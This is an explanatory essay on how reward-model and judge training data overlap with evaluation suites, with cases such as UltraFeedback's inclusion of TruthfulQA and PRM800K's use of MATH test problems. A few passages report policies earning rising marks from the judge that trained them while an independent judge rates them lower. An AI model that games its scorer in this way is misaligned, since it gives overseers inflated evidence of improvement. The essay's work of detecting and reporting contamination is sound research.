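# When reward models and judges are trained on the prompts used for evaluation

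## Reward models, judges and the kinds of overlap with an evaluation

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that can already follow instructions so that its answers come closer to the ones people prefer. The model being adjusted is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. No formula defines a tactful email or a clear explanation, so developers need a scorer that can assign numbers to many thousands of answers without a person reading each one. The scorer may be a reward model, which developers fit to a record of choices between answers, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. For narrow requirements, such as a word limit, it can be a checker, which is a program or model that tests whether an answer meets one stated condition.

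After training, the developers run the policy on an evaluation suite, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and report the result. A higher score is weaker evidence of a better model if the training and the suite share material. For instance, the scorer used in training may have learned from the suite's prompts, or the developers may use it again to grade the final result.

### From a prompt to a reported score

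Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the classic procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the policy against that reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also lists three steps: feedback collection, reward modeling and policy optimization. For tracing shared material, it is more useful to count five steps, including the choice of prompts at the beginning and the evaluation at the end, because these two matter as much as anything in between.

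*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes all five steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, OpenAI collected prompts, mostly ones that customers had typed into a web interface for earlier versions of the model. Second, hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, where a pair is one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A judge can also make these comparisons, and now often does. Third, OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Fourth, the policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. For the evaluation,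 people rated answers to prompts that OpenAI had kept out of training.

The fourth step needs prompts but no human labels, so evaluation prompts can enter training there even when the preference pairs contain none. Developers also often repeat the middle steps, gathering new comparisons on the improved policy, so a prompt set with no evaluation prompts in the first round may contain some by the third.

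Scorers are also used outside training itself. OpenAI used its reward model to choose among candidate versions of the supervised model that came before reinforcement learning, and to pick the best introductory text for the GPT-3 baseline. It made both choices on separate validation prompts and based its main result on human ratings. A team with less data might well make such choices on the evaluation suite itself.

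### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first answer over the second. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

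$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give 0.31 again, since only the difference counts.

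A reward model can lower this loss by learning what makes answers better in general or by memorizing the pairs, so its accuracy on training pairs is poor evidence of its accuracy on other pairs. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons together to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the same answer came up several times in one pass through the data, and the model overfitted within that pass. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of the eighteen best reward models they trained had a second pass.

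*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses a simple classification loss that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The change in the policy's probabilities relative to a frozen reference model serves as the reward, so the policy is trained directly on any evaluation prompt among the pairs.

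### Two claims that overlap can spoil

Papers in this area make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a reward model ranks answers accurately, meaning that when one answer in a pair is known to be better, the model usually gives it the higher score. The second is that a policy improved.

A judge's accuracy on standard tests is weaker evidence than one might hope that it will train a good policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy with each of two judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three standard tests. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other. The researchers attribute this to the second judge more often reaching the right verdict for a bad reason, such as choosing a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points.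 On one of the three standard tests, 59% of its correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 40% for the other judge.

Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their test was more closely linked to how well reward models selected answers than to how well they worked in reinforcement learning. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, results levelled off, with models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 on the test producing similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy and its training prompts. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Part of the reason is that, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, during training a reward model scores only the training prompts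 and the policy's current answers, and both may look quite unlike the pairs in a public test.

Overlap can therefore undermine either claim without affecting the other. A reward model that was trained on the pairs in RewardBench, the most widely used test of its kind, may have an overstated accuracy and still train a policy that does better on fresh prompts. A reward model whose accuracy was measured correctly can also be used to train a policy on the same prompts that are later used to evaluate that policy, which may overstate the policy's performance.

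Most tests of reward models borrow their prompts from suites that developers use to evaluate policies. If a reward model does well on such a test and the policy trained with it then does well on the matching suite, shared prompts may account for part of the agreement. For this reason, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their test from unpublished user prompts and checked the prompts against twenty common evaluations.

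### Six kinds of overlap

Overlap here means only that training and evaluation share material, whether or not the score changes as a result. It comes in six kinds, each with an invented example:

1. Same prompt and same answers. A reward model's training data contains "Explain tides to a child" with the two answers that the test will later ask it to rank.
2. Same prompt, different answers. The suite asks for a note declining a wedding invitation, and the preference pairs include that request with answers from two older models.
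3. Same source distribution. A company takes 10,000 questions from one month of its help desk, trains on 9,000 and tests on the other 1,000.
4. Same categories or templates. The suite is full of requests like "Describe a city without using the letter e", and the developers write thousands of new training prompts on that pattern.
5. Same or related scorer. One language model chooses the preferred answer in every training pair and later picks the winner in the final comparison.
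6. Choices made by looking at the suite. A team trains twenty versions with different settings, runs them all on the suite and reports the best.

A shared prompt does more damage to an evaluation when the answers are shared too, at least for a reward model, because the prompt, the two answers and the label together make up the test item and its answer key. *DCR* (2025) similarly distinguishes, for ordinary benchmarks, between exposure to the test items alone and exposure to the items with their labels. A policy has to write its own answer, so there is often no answer key to leak, but training may have revealed what kind of answer won on that prompt before.

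Deleting matching prompts removes the first two kinds of overlap, but not a shared source or a shared template. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports comparing 12,999 candidate training prompts with five suites and removing 27 likely copies, while deliberately keeping prompts that only resembled the suites in task type or template. That choice is defensible, because a writing model has to practise writing, but "decontaminated" then means something narrower than a reader may suppose. Even a private test set would not help much with this kind of overlap. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes by which information about answers can reach a model into five types, and finds that holding the test set back closes one of them. According to the paper, a model can succeed on new items by relying on a familiar pattern.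 It cites models that score highly on newly written word problems but often fail when someone changes the names or numbers.

Training and evaluation can overlap without sharing any text if the same model scores both. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job in two roles, and that one should not replace the other, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned increasingly high marks from the judge that trained them while a separate, stronger judge marked them down. The same model can also be reused in less obvious roles. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) lists separate roles for writing training examples, filtering them, supplying the reward and grading the final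 result, with human labels as a fifth. The judge that supplied the reward took no part in the final grading, but the model that wrote the examples cast one of the three votes in it.

Choices made by looking at the suite are the hardest to detect from outside, because searching the training data won't reveal them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) classes repeated queries to the same test set as a separate route, alongside shared rows and near-duplicates. The effect can occur without bad faith. Lambert reports that scores on most current post-training evaluations vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the evaluation setup stays the same. If twenty versions are equally good and the standard deviation is one point, the highest-scoring version will beat the average by nearly two points. Lambert adds that laboratories choose some suites to improve on and keep others as true tests, and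 that none discloses which are which.

### Overlap, leakage and inflation

Some overlap is desirable. A company that builds a help-desk assistant should test it on the questions its own customers ask, because a gain on those questions is a real gain for those customers. OpenAI's main evaluation of InstructGPT similarly used prompts from the same source as the training data, though from customers whose prompts it had not trained on. The paper acknowledges that such prompts probably put the GPT-3 baselines at a disadvantage. The result holds for people who use the product as those customers did, but it would be wrong to present it as a gain in following instructions of every kind. Angulo and colleagues similarly say that prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability, so whether the same training data is a problem depends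 on the claim.

Evaluation prompts should be kept separate from training prompts, but sharing prompts between the reward model and the policy during training can even help. Malik and colleagues found that policies performed significantly worse when the reward model was trained on a different distribution of prompts than the one used to tune the policy.

Leakage is overlap that changes the evaluation score. Inflation is the part of a reported score or gain that would disappear without the overlap. Suppose a policy's score on a suite rises from 40 to 52, but the same training without the overlapping prompts would have raised it only to 49. The reported gain is 12 points, and the inflation is 3. Usually nobody has done the training run without the overlap, so inflation is nearly always an estimate. It can also be zero or negative, since the overlapping prompts may be badly labeled.

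Matching text is weak evidence of any of this. *SRPO* (2026) reports a search for any eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both its training data and any of seven benchmarks. The search flagged three of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, all because of stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Removing those three changed the score from 81.2 to 81.0, well within the noise.

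At the other extreme, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt to inflate benchmark scores. The researchers fine-tuned one model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. Across the six benchmarks, the clean model averaged 42.47 and the contaminated model 53.27. The 10.8-point difference is a rough estimate of inflation because the contaminated model was also trained on fewer clean examples. The difference varied by benchmark, and on AMC23 both models scored 77.50. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.18, higher than the contaminated one. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which copies example answers, so the 10.8-point figure does not carry over to a reward model that has only seen the prompts.

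## How benchmark prompts get into reward and judge training data

In the best-documented cases of overlap, nobody seems to have set out to inflate a score. The builders of one preference dataset included a whole benchmark because its questions suited their purpose. OpenAI trained a reward model on most of a test set and disclosed it. Other researchers built a benchmark from prompts that people were already training on. Benchmark prompts can also enter through text written by a language model or logs of user conversations. Unless someone removes them, they carry over to any later dataset that copies from one containing them.

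### A preference dataset that includes a benchmark

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes what was then the largest public preference dataset of its kind. The researchers gathered 63,967 prompts from six public sources and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To cover truthfulness, the researchers included every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They note that TruthfulQA's reference answers make it easier for the grader to judge honesty. The labels on these questions may therefore contain information from the benchmark's answer key.

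Cui and colleagues checked for contamination by searching their data for runs of 13 consecutive words that also appeared in any of three test sets, and removed the 48 matching samples. TruthfulQA was not one of the three test sets. They advise users to decontaminate the data against their own evaluations.

In 2023 Nathan Lambert was helping to build a model on UltraFeedback at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. Posting as natolambert, Lambert reported the dataset's overlap with TruthfulQA to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that used TruthfulQA as one of its tests. In the thread, *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert named Zephyr-7b-beta as an affected model and said the data probably gave an unrealistic boost, but was unsure how to filter such models out. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, ideally with sources,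 and later closed the thread for inactivity.

In another thread on the same board, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, users traced several models near the top of the ranking to one of these two preference datasets. Nectar also contained TruthfulQA prompts, as its source labels showed. Many submitters had never trained on either dataset. They had merged existing models by combining their weights, and one of the ancestors was contaminated. For example, LeoScorpius was trained on Nectar, trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 was based on trinity-v1, and a fourth model included go-bruins.

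The tracing also wrongly listed SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. Its developers had used UltraFeedback, but in AI2's cleaned version, which left out the TruthfulQA prompts. A maintainer tested the listed models, reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA, and said the leaderboard would flag them and hide flagged models by default. Some users objected that go-bruins was the best small model they had tried for dialogue and humour. They may well have been right, since a model can be good at conversation and still have an inflated TruthfulQA score.

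Argilla, a company that makes tools for building datasets, had tuned its Notus-7B-v1 model on UltraFeedback without knowing that the dataset contained TruthfulQA prompts. In *Update README.md*, alvarobartt added a warning to the model's page that its TruthfulQA result was likely inaccurate and promised to drop the prompts from future releases. AI2 and Argilla both published cleaned versions of the dataset, which YodelJudo mentioned in *TruthfulQA contamination* when asking another developer whether its model would get a clean second version.

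Deleting only the rows labelled "TruthfulQA" from UltraFeedback may leave some TruthfulQA questions behind. The dataset also includes 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and any of those users could have pasted in a TruthfulQA question. A prompt like that would be labelled "ShareGPT", so a filter would have to compare its text with the benchmark questions to find it.

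UltraFeedback is still in use. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same policies on five preference datasets with identical settings. Training on UltraFeedback raised TruthfulQA scores only modestly. A policy based on Llama 3.1 rose from 46.84 to 50.26 with UltraFeedback, but to 56.15 with a dataset made up entirely of coding problems. A policy based on Qwen 2.5 rose from 51.64 to 53.95 with UltraFeedback and to 52.10 with the coding data. None of these runs isolates the TruthfulQA rows, so they don't measure how much those rows inflate scores. The Llama result does show that a TruthfulQA score can rise by nine points for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's prompts.

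The same study shows how a dataset's contents can end up in other datasets. TuluDPO, with about 273,000 preference pairs, draws partly on UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs from all five datasets to make a new one, UltraMix, using a reward model that had itself trained partly on UltraFeedback. TruthfulQA questions could therefore affect UltraMix both as rows in the data and through the reward model's scores, which were used to select the rows. With the Llama policy, the final UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 6.5 points on TruthfulQA, its largest lead on any of the 14 benchmarks. Leakage could produce that pattern, but so could better data, and with the Qwen policy the largest lead was on mathematics.

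TruthfulQA's creators have released a new multiple-choice version, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, because a flaw in the old ones could have inflated scores. They found very similar results on both versions. The flaw was separate from the overlap with UltraFeedback, and changing the answer options would not undo training on the questions.

### A test split used for training

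MATH is a collection of 12,500 competition problems, which its creators split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and released the labels as PRM800K. To reduce overfitting, they added 4,500 of the test problems to the training set and evaluated only on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500.

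The paper states this plainly. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward model on 500 held-out problems, and it picked a correct solution to 78.2% of them. They also tested it on science and mathematics questions from exams released after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. When the reward model chose among 100 solutions to each question, 72.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 61.3% for taking the most common answer. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the MATH problems it trained on.

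Trouble starts when someone trains on PRM800K and then reports a score on the full MATH test set, because 90% of that test is in the training data. Suppose a reward model finds a correct solution to 80% of the problems it has seen and 70% of those it hasn't. On the full test it would score

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 70 = 79,$$

so nine points of its score would be inflation. The labels make matters worse, since a solution whose steps are all marked correct normally ends with the right answer. A policy can be exposed as well, either by training on the 12,000 problems directly or by learning from a reward model that did.

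Reporting only on MATH-500 avoids this but makes the scores less precise. At a score of 78%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems is about ±3.6 points with 500 problems and ±1.1 with 5,000, so two methods that differ by two points on MATH-500 may well be equally good.

The 12,000/500 split is now common, but the names are used inconsistently. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the split correctly, training on 12,000 problems and testing on 500, but also applies the name "Math-500" to the original 7,500 training problems. Readers can tell what a paper trained on from the number of problems. Training on the original 7,500 leaves the whole MATH test set available for evaluation, while training on 12,000 leaves only the 500.

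Newer datasets reuse the split. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes Epic50k, which uses 3,500 questions drawn at random from the 12,000, in fixed proportions by difficulty. If MATH's test problems are spread evenly through the pool, about 1,300 of the 3,500 came from the test set. That doesn't affect results on MATH-500, but someone who knows only that Epic50k "uses MATH" could easily report results on all 5,000 test problems.

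Even sticking to MATH-500 doesn't protect every evaluation, because tests of reward models may use other MATH problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) introduced a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a mathematical solution. Before training a comparison reward model on PRM800K, it removed every training sample whose problem also appeared in the test.

### A benchmark built from training data

A benchmark sometimes takes its prompts from existing training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark for testing judges. Each of its 419 items has a prompt, one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. For 100 items, the researchers adapted existing preference pairs, some of them from a collection that pools 15 preference datasets. For the other 319, they sampled instructions from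 Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT and made the wrong answer deceptively attractive. All three are datasets for training models to follow instructions, so a judge may well have trained on LLMBar's prompts before LLMBar existed.

This overlap could raise or lower a judge's accuracy. For the largest group of difficult items (134), Zeng and colleagues matched each prompt with a similar one from the same dataset and used the dataset's answer to the similar prompt as the wrong answer. If the prompt asked for a summary of a story, the wrong answer might be a polished review of it. On an Alpaca item, every model trained on Alpaca has learned to imitate that wrong answer, which might make the judge more likely to prefer it. In other groups, the dataset's own answer was sometimes the correct one, and familiarity should help the judge on those items. The two effects could offset each other, so average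 accuracy could hide both.

Checking a dataset on the day of its release can't prevent this kind of overlap, because the benchmark may appear months later. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations with chatbots and recommends them both for fine-tuning and as a source of new benchmark questions. One team could fine-tune on these conversations while another builds a benchmark from them, and the two could end up with shared prompts without either team copying from the other.

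### Prompts that a language model wrote

Developers often ask a language model to write training prompts. If that model memorized a benchmark's prompts during training, it may reproduce some of them, and the new dataset's records will list the model as their source. Magpie, the framework that Djuhera and colleagues used to label their data, can also generate prompts this way. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes what a user might ask. The best-known case is Skywork's data for training reward models, in which some Magpie prompts matched prompts in RewardBench.

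When a model writes a prompt that matches one in a benchmark, it may have recited the prompt from its training data or come up with it independently. Many people and models could independently produce "Write a poem about autumn", but recitation is a much better explanation for a match on a long prompt with several odd requirements. The prompt's origin is hard to confirm in either case because developers seldom publish the training data of the model that wrote it.

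Generators can also stay too close to an example. In methods such as Evol-Instruct, a language model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder or more varied. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for instructions that were similar to a given one but different enough to need another answer, it often just replaced a few phrases with related ones. If the starting example is a benchmark prompt, a rewrite like that could leak the prompt's content into the training data without being caught by a search for exact copies.

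### Logs of real users' conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for their consent. Some people who try a new chatbot ask it benchmark questions, and a free interface also lets people run a whole evaluation cheaply.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports overlap between public datasets and AI2's own evaluation suite. GPT-4 conversations in WildChat overlapped with 9.0% of the prompts in JailbreakTrigger, a safety test made of prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In all, AI2 listed nine public datasets that overlapped with more than 5% of at least one evaluation. It trained on decontaminated versions of five and left out the other four. AI2 generally advises expecting benchmark questions in ShareGPT, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

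When a prompt appears in both a safety test and training data, it can be hard to tell whether one copied it from the other. Prompts that defeat a chatbot's rules circulate widely online, where users copy them to try out and researchers collect them for tests, so the test and the training data may both have drawn on the same forum post. The effect on the evaluation is much the same either way, because the prompt is not new to a policy or scorer that trained on it.

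WildChat has since grown to several million conversations, and some of the newer data doesn't look like conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity late in the collection period and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. Automated traffic is an obvious place to look for benchmark prompts, though the spikes don't prove that anyone was running benchmarks.

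Some logs overlap little with benchmarks. *VisionArena* (2024) compared its conversations about images with the questions in several benchmarks, using a measure of similarity in meaning that also catches light rewording. It found matches for 1.3% of the questions in MMMU Pro, 0.4% of those in MMMU, and none in two others. These figures aren't directly comparable with AI2's, since the two teams used different methods and very different tests, but they are a good reason to measure the overlap before discarding a dataset.

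### Tracing UltraFeedback source by source

Tracing a dataset's provenance means listing its sources and identifying which evaluations each one could overlap with. UltraFeedback is a convenient example because Cui and colleagues list all six of its sources.

| Source | What they took | Where to look for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Every question | TruthfulQA itself |
| FalseQA | The whole training split | FalseQA's test split, which has the same kind of question |
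| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 prompts at random | Its own test set, and benchmarks whose prompts a model may have rewritten |
| UltraChat | 10,000 prompts at random | Its own test set, and benchmarks that the generating model may have learned |
| ShareGPT | 20,000 prompts at random | LLMBar, and any benchmark whose questions users pasted into ChatGPT |
| FLAN | 3,000 prompts from one subset and 10 per task from three others | Any benchmark among FLAN's tasks |

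Anyone who wants to report a TruthfulQA score should first remove the TruthfulQA rows, then search the other five sources for the same questions. Only the training split of FalseQA was included, but an evaluation can use that split too, so it is worth checking. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, evaluates on the training splits of some benchmarks to get larger samples, so it decontaminates the data for a late stage of pretraining by removing matches to every split of every benchmark in its evaluation software. The same caution applies to FLAN, which gathers examples from many existing language tasks.

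For Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, the search for 13-word matches dealt with exact copies of test prompts. The remaining training prompts still come from the same source as the tests, so a gain on UltraChat's test set is a gain on prompts similar to those used in training. The list of sources is little help with ShareGPT, because you can't tell from the name what users typed. Finding test prompts there requires searching the text.

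Some developers now run searches of this kind when they prepare training sets. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports searching the fine-tuning data for benchmark matches before using it, and removing 3,272 samples from 33 datasets. The developers also reviewed the matches by hand, because Quranic verses and standard instructions appear in thousands of documents as well as in the benchmarks. One such passage matched 11,485 documents.

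GPT-4 graded every answer in UltraFeedback and wrote some of them, so an evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge relies on the same model that scored the training data.

The trace should then identify the specific copy that a team downloaded. "We trained on UltraFeedback" could mean the original, AI2's cleaned version, Argilla's version, or the portion inside TuluDPO. If a paper gives the exact dataset name and version, readers don't have to guess, as the leaderboard's users did with SOLAR.

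## How many published papers share prompts, categories or scorers with their evaluation

No published study seems to measure how common this overlap is across the field. That would require drawing a random sample of papers on preference tuning, reward models and judges, and comparing each paper's training prompts and scorers with those used in its evaluation. Existing counts are narrower, covering how many developers disclose overlap, where tests of reward models get their prompts, and which models people use as judges.

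### How many developers disclose overlap

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined whether outsiders had enough information to judge how far the training data of 30 developers' flagship models overlapped with the public tests each developer reported. Outsiders had enough information for nine models, four of which had open training data. The developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap or, in Apple's case, an account of how they filtered the data beforehand. Outsiders lacked enough information for the remaining 21 models (one passage in the paper gives 23, but its table lists 21).

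A developer passed if it released its training data, or if it reported how much that data overlapped with its tests and clearly described how it measured the overlap. Zhang and colleagues didn't grade the methods, which they considered inconsistent and often incomplete. They gave every developer that failed a chance to respond.

Nine out of 30 is therefore a rate of disclosure, and a developer could pass with a great deal of overlap. GPT-4 passed because OpenAI had published an analysis. Zhang and colleagues also use GPT-4 as a cautionary example, because it solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Some of the 21 models that failed may have had very little overlap. The figure covers only results from before September 2024, and the criteria don't cover preference data separately.

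Angulo and colleagues used their five types of contamination in a newer audit of 21 documents released by seven organizations and 20 evaluation papers. Two coders from outside the team reviewed them using a fixed set of questions. None of the 41 documents addressed all five types.

The audit also shows how hard a field-wide count would be. The two coders' agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the question, with a median of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single coder who repeated the work agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.84. Most of the disagreement was about whether a question applied to a document, and much less was about what the document stated. Anyone counting shared categories would probably run into the same problem, because coders might disagree about whether "write a poem without the letter e" and "write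 an email in under 50 words" belong in the same category.

### Where tests of reward models get their prompts

When Malik and colleagues introduced RewardBench 2, they compared it with earlier tests of reward models. Their comparison has nine entries and lists the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations separately. Only RewardBench 2 and the human-preference half of Preference Proxy Evaluations have unseen prompts. RMB uses prompts that people wrote, but they are not unseen.

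Seven of nine is a high share, but the nine benchmarks were chosen for comparison with a new one. The count also doesn't show whether anyone trained a reward model on the prompts.

Prompts can also be only partly unseen. Most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished user prompts, but 450 safety prompts came from an existing dataset called CoCoNot, and Malik and colleagues wrote another 102 with some help from AI models. For the 160 items on following precise instructions, they added a constraint from another benchmark's list to each user prompt, so these items have new wording but share categories with that benchmark. Malik and colleagues searched for matching text and found no overlap, but such a search would miss shared categories.

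Malik and colleagues also found a possible sign that developers had tuned reward models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions were less closely related for outside models than for the team's own models. This evidence is weak because the outside models came from many teams, whose different data and methods could also have weakened the relationship. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on the new version, but this drop doesn't measure how inflated the old scores were. The new test is harder, and a model that guesses gets 25% on most of it, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

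### Which models people use as judges

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on judges that favor models trained on output from the judge itself or a closely related model. In an appendix, they examine how often researchers evaluate models with such a related judge. The leaderboards AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard and the benchmark MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge and included models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from GPT models' answers. The appendix also cites six studies that used the same or related models to produce training data and to evaluate the result.

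Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread. They may be right, but they don't say how many studies they looked through, so readers can't calculate a rate. Li or Sun co-wrote three of the six studies listed, which suggests that the list consists of examples they already knew.

According to Lambert, judges worked well enough for evaluation that many people began using them in place of reward models, both to create preference data and to apply it. A team that already has a judge for evaluation or training will naturally use it for both.

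The choice of judges is also narrow. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, as of November 2025 and found 650 papers that mention language models and judging. The researchers read the 49 that also concerned multilingual work or languages with little data, and kept the 33 in which a model actually evaluated something. They report that 26 of the 33 used a version of OpenAI's GPT as a judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges.

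The survey doesn't cover training, so it doesn't show how many of the 26 also trained on GPT's answers or verdicts. But if most researchers use one family of models for grading, and many also get training data from it, related models will often supply both the training data and the grades, even if nobody plans it. Adding a judge from another company makes the results less dependent on one model's preferences. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), for example, reports comparisons by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether either judge is independent of the training still depends on where the training answers and their labels came from.

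### Twelve papers compared

The table below compares twelve papers, ten of them from 2025 and 2026. It can show which kinds of overlap recur, but not how common overlap is across published papers, because the twelve are a convenience sample. Some were already familiar for their data or choice of scorer, and others came from keyword searches of arXiv, a preprint server. These searches are more likely to find papers that discuss overlap, so the sample probably contains more decontamination and more independent scorers than the field as a whole.

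The most common overlap in the table is a shared source, which seven of the twelve papers have. The two older examples are OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Lightman and colleagues' work on the MATH problems. More recently, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better passages. It split one public dataset, Natural Questions, into 79,000 training examples and 9,000 evaluation examples. This is a reasonable test of whether the policy learned to rewrite questions of that kind, but it gives little evidence about performance on financial documents, which motivated the paper.

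Bansal and colleagues' training and evaluation scorers also overlap. Part of the reward depends on whether passages containing the answer appear among the first three results, and how high they rank. The two reported measures, Recall@3 and MRR@3, also depend on those three results. The policy was therefore trained on nearly the same thing it was evaluated on, but so was a baseline rewarded for getting an answer into the top three. The new reward's advantage over that baseline, up to 6% in Recall@3, must have another cause. The rest of the reward comes from a judge using a rubric that the team distilled from experts' explanations of about 100 rewrites. They checked the rubric on the same rewrites, but against the experts' outcome labels, which they had held out.

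Splitting a shared source by group is a stricter test than splitting it at random. OpenAI split its prompts by customer, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, split theirs by country. They trained a policy to turn LinkedIn members' profiles into job-search queries, using about 80,000 profiles, and held out about 50,000 from other countries. During training, a small Qwen model assigned rewards using a five-part rubric. For the main evaluation, a larger Llama model graded 1,000 queries using a rubric with a sixth part that wasn't used in training. The best policy improved on its starting point by 0.265 under the training judge and 0.111 under the evaluation judge. Liu and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of the new rubric from that of the new judge.

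**Related scorers.** In six of the twelve papers, at least one final scorer is the same as, or closely related to, the scorer behind the training data or reward. This was sometimes deliberate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted a large judge, called Gold, to readers' votes on Reddit stories. They used Gold to label the pairs for training smaller judges, used the smaller judges to train policies to write stories, and then used Gold to rate the policies. This lets them see when a small judge's scores diverge from Gold's. However, the results measure how highly Gold rates the stories, which isn't quite the same as how good they are. Gold matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

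Raychev and colleagues also used the same 1,000 records to validate Gold, validate the smaller judges and supply the evaluation prompts. Gold was not trained on any of these records. But the paper's main comparisons use each policy's highest rating, or the average of its top five, from about 47 snapshots taken during training. This selects snapshots by their ratings on the evaluation suite, which can make a large difference. For example, one policy peaked at 803 rating points and ended at 501. The paper applied the same rule to both kinds of judge, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the peak ratings themselves.

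*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* has a similar design, in which a "gold-standard" judge labels the data used to train other judges. Their test set is 738 examples from the same mixture as their training data. A judge that does well on it has learned to imitate the gold-standard judge on familiar kinds of prompts.

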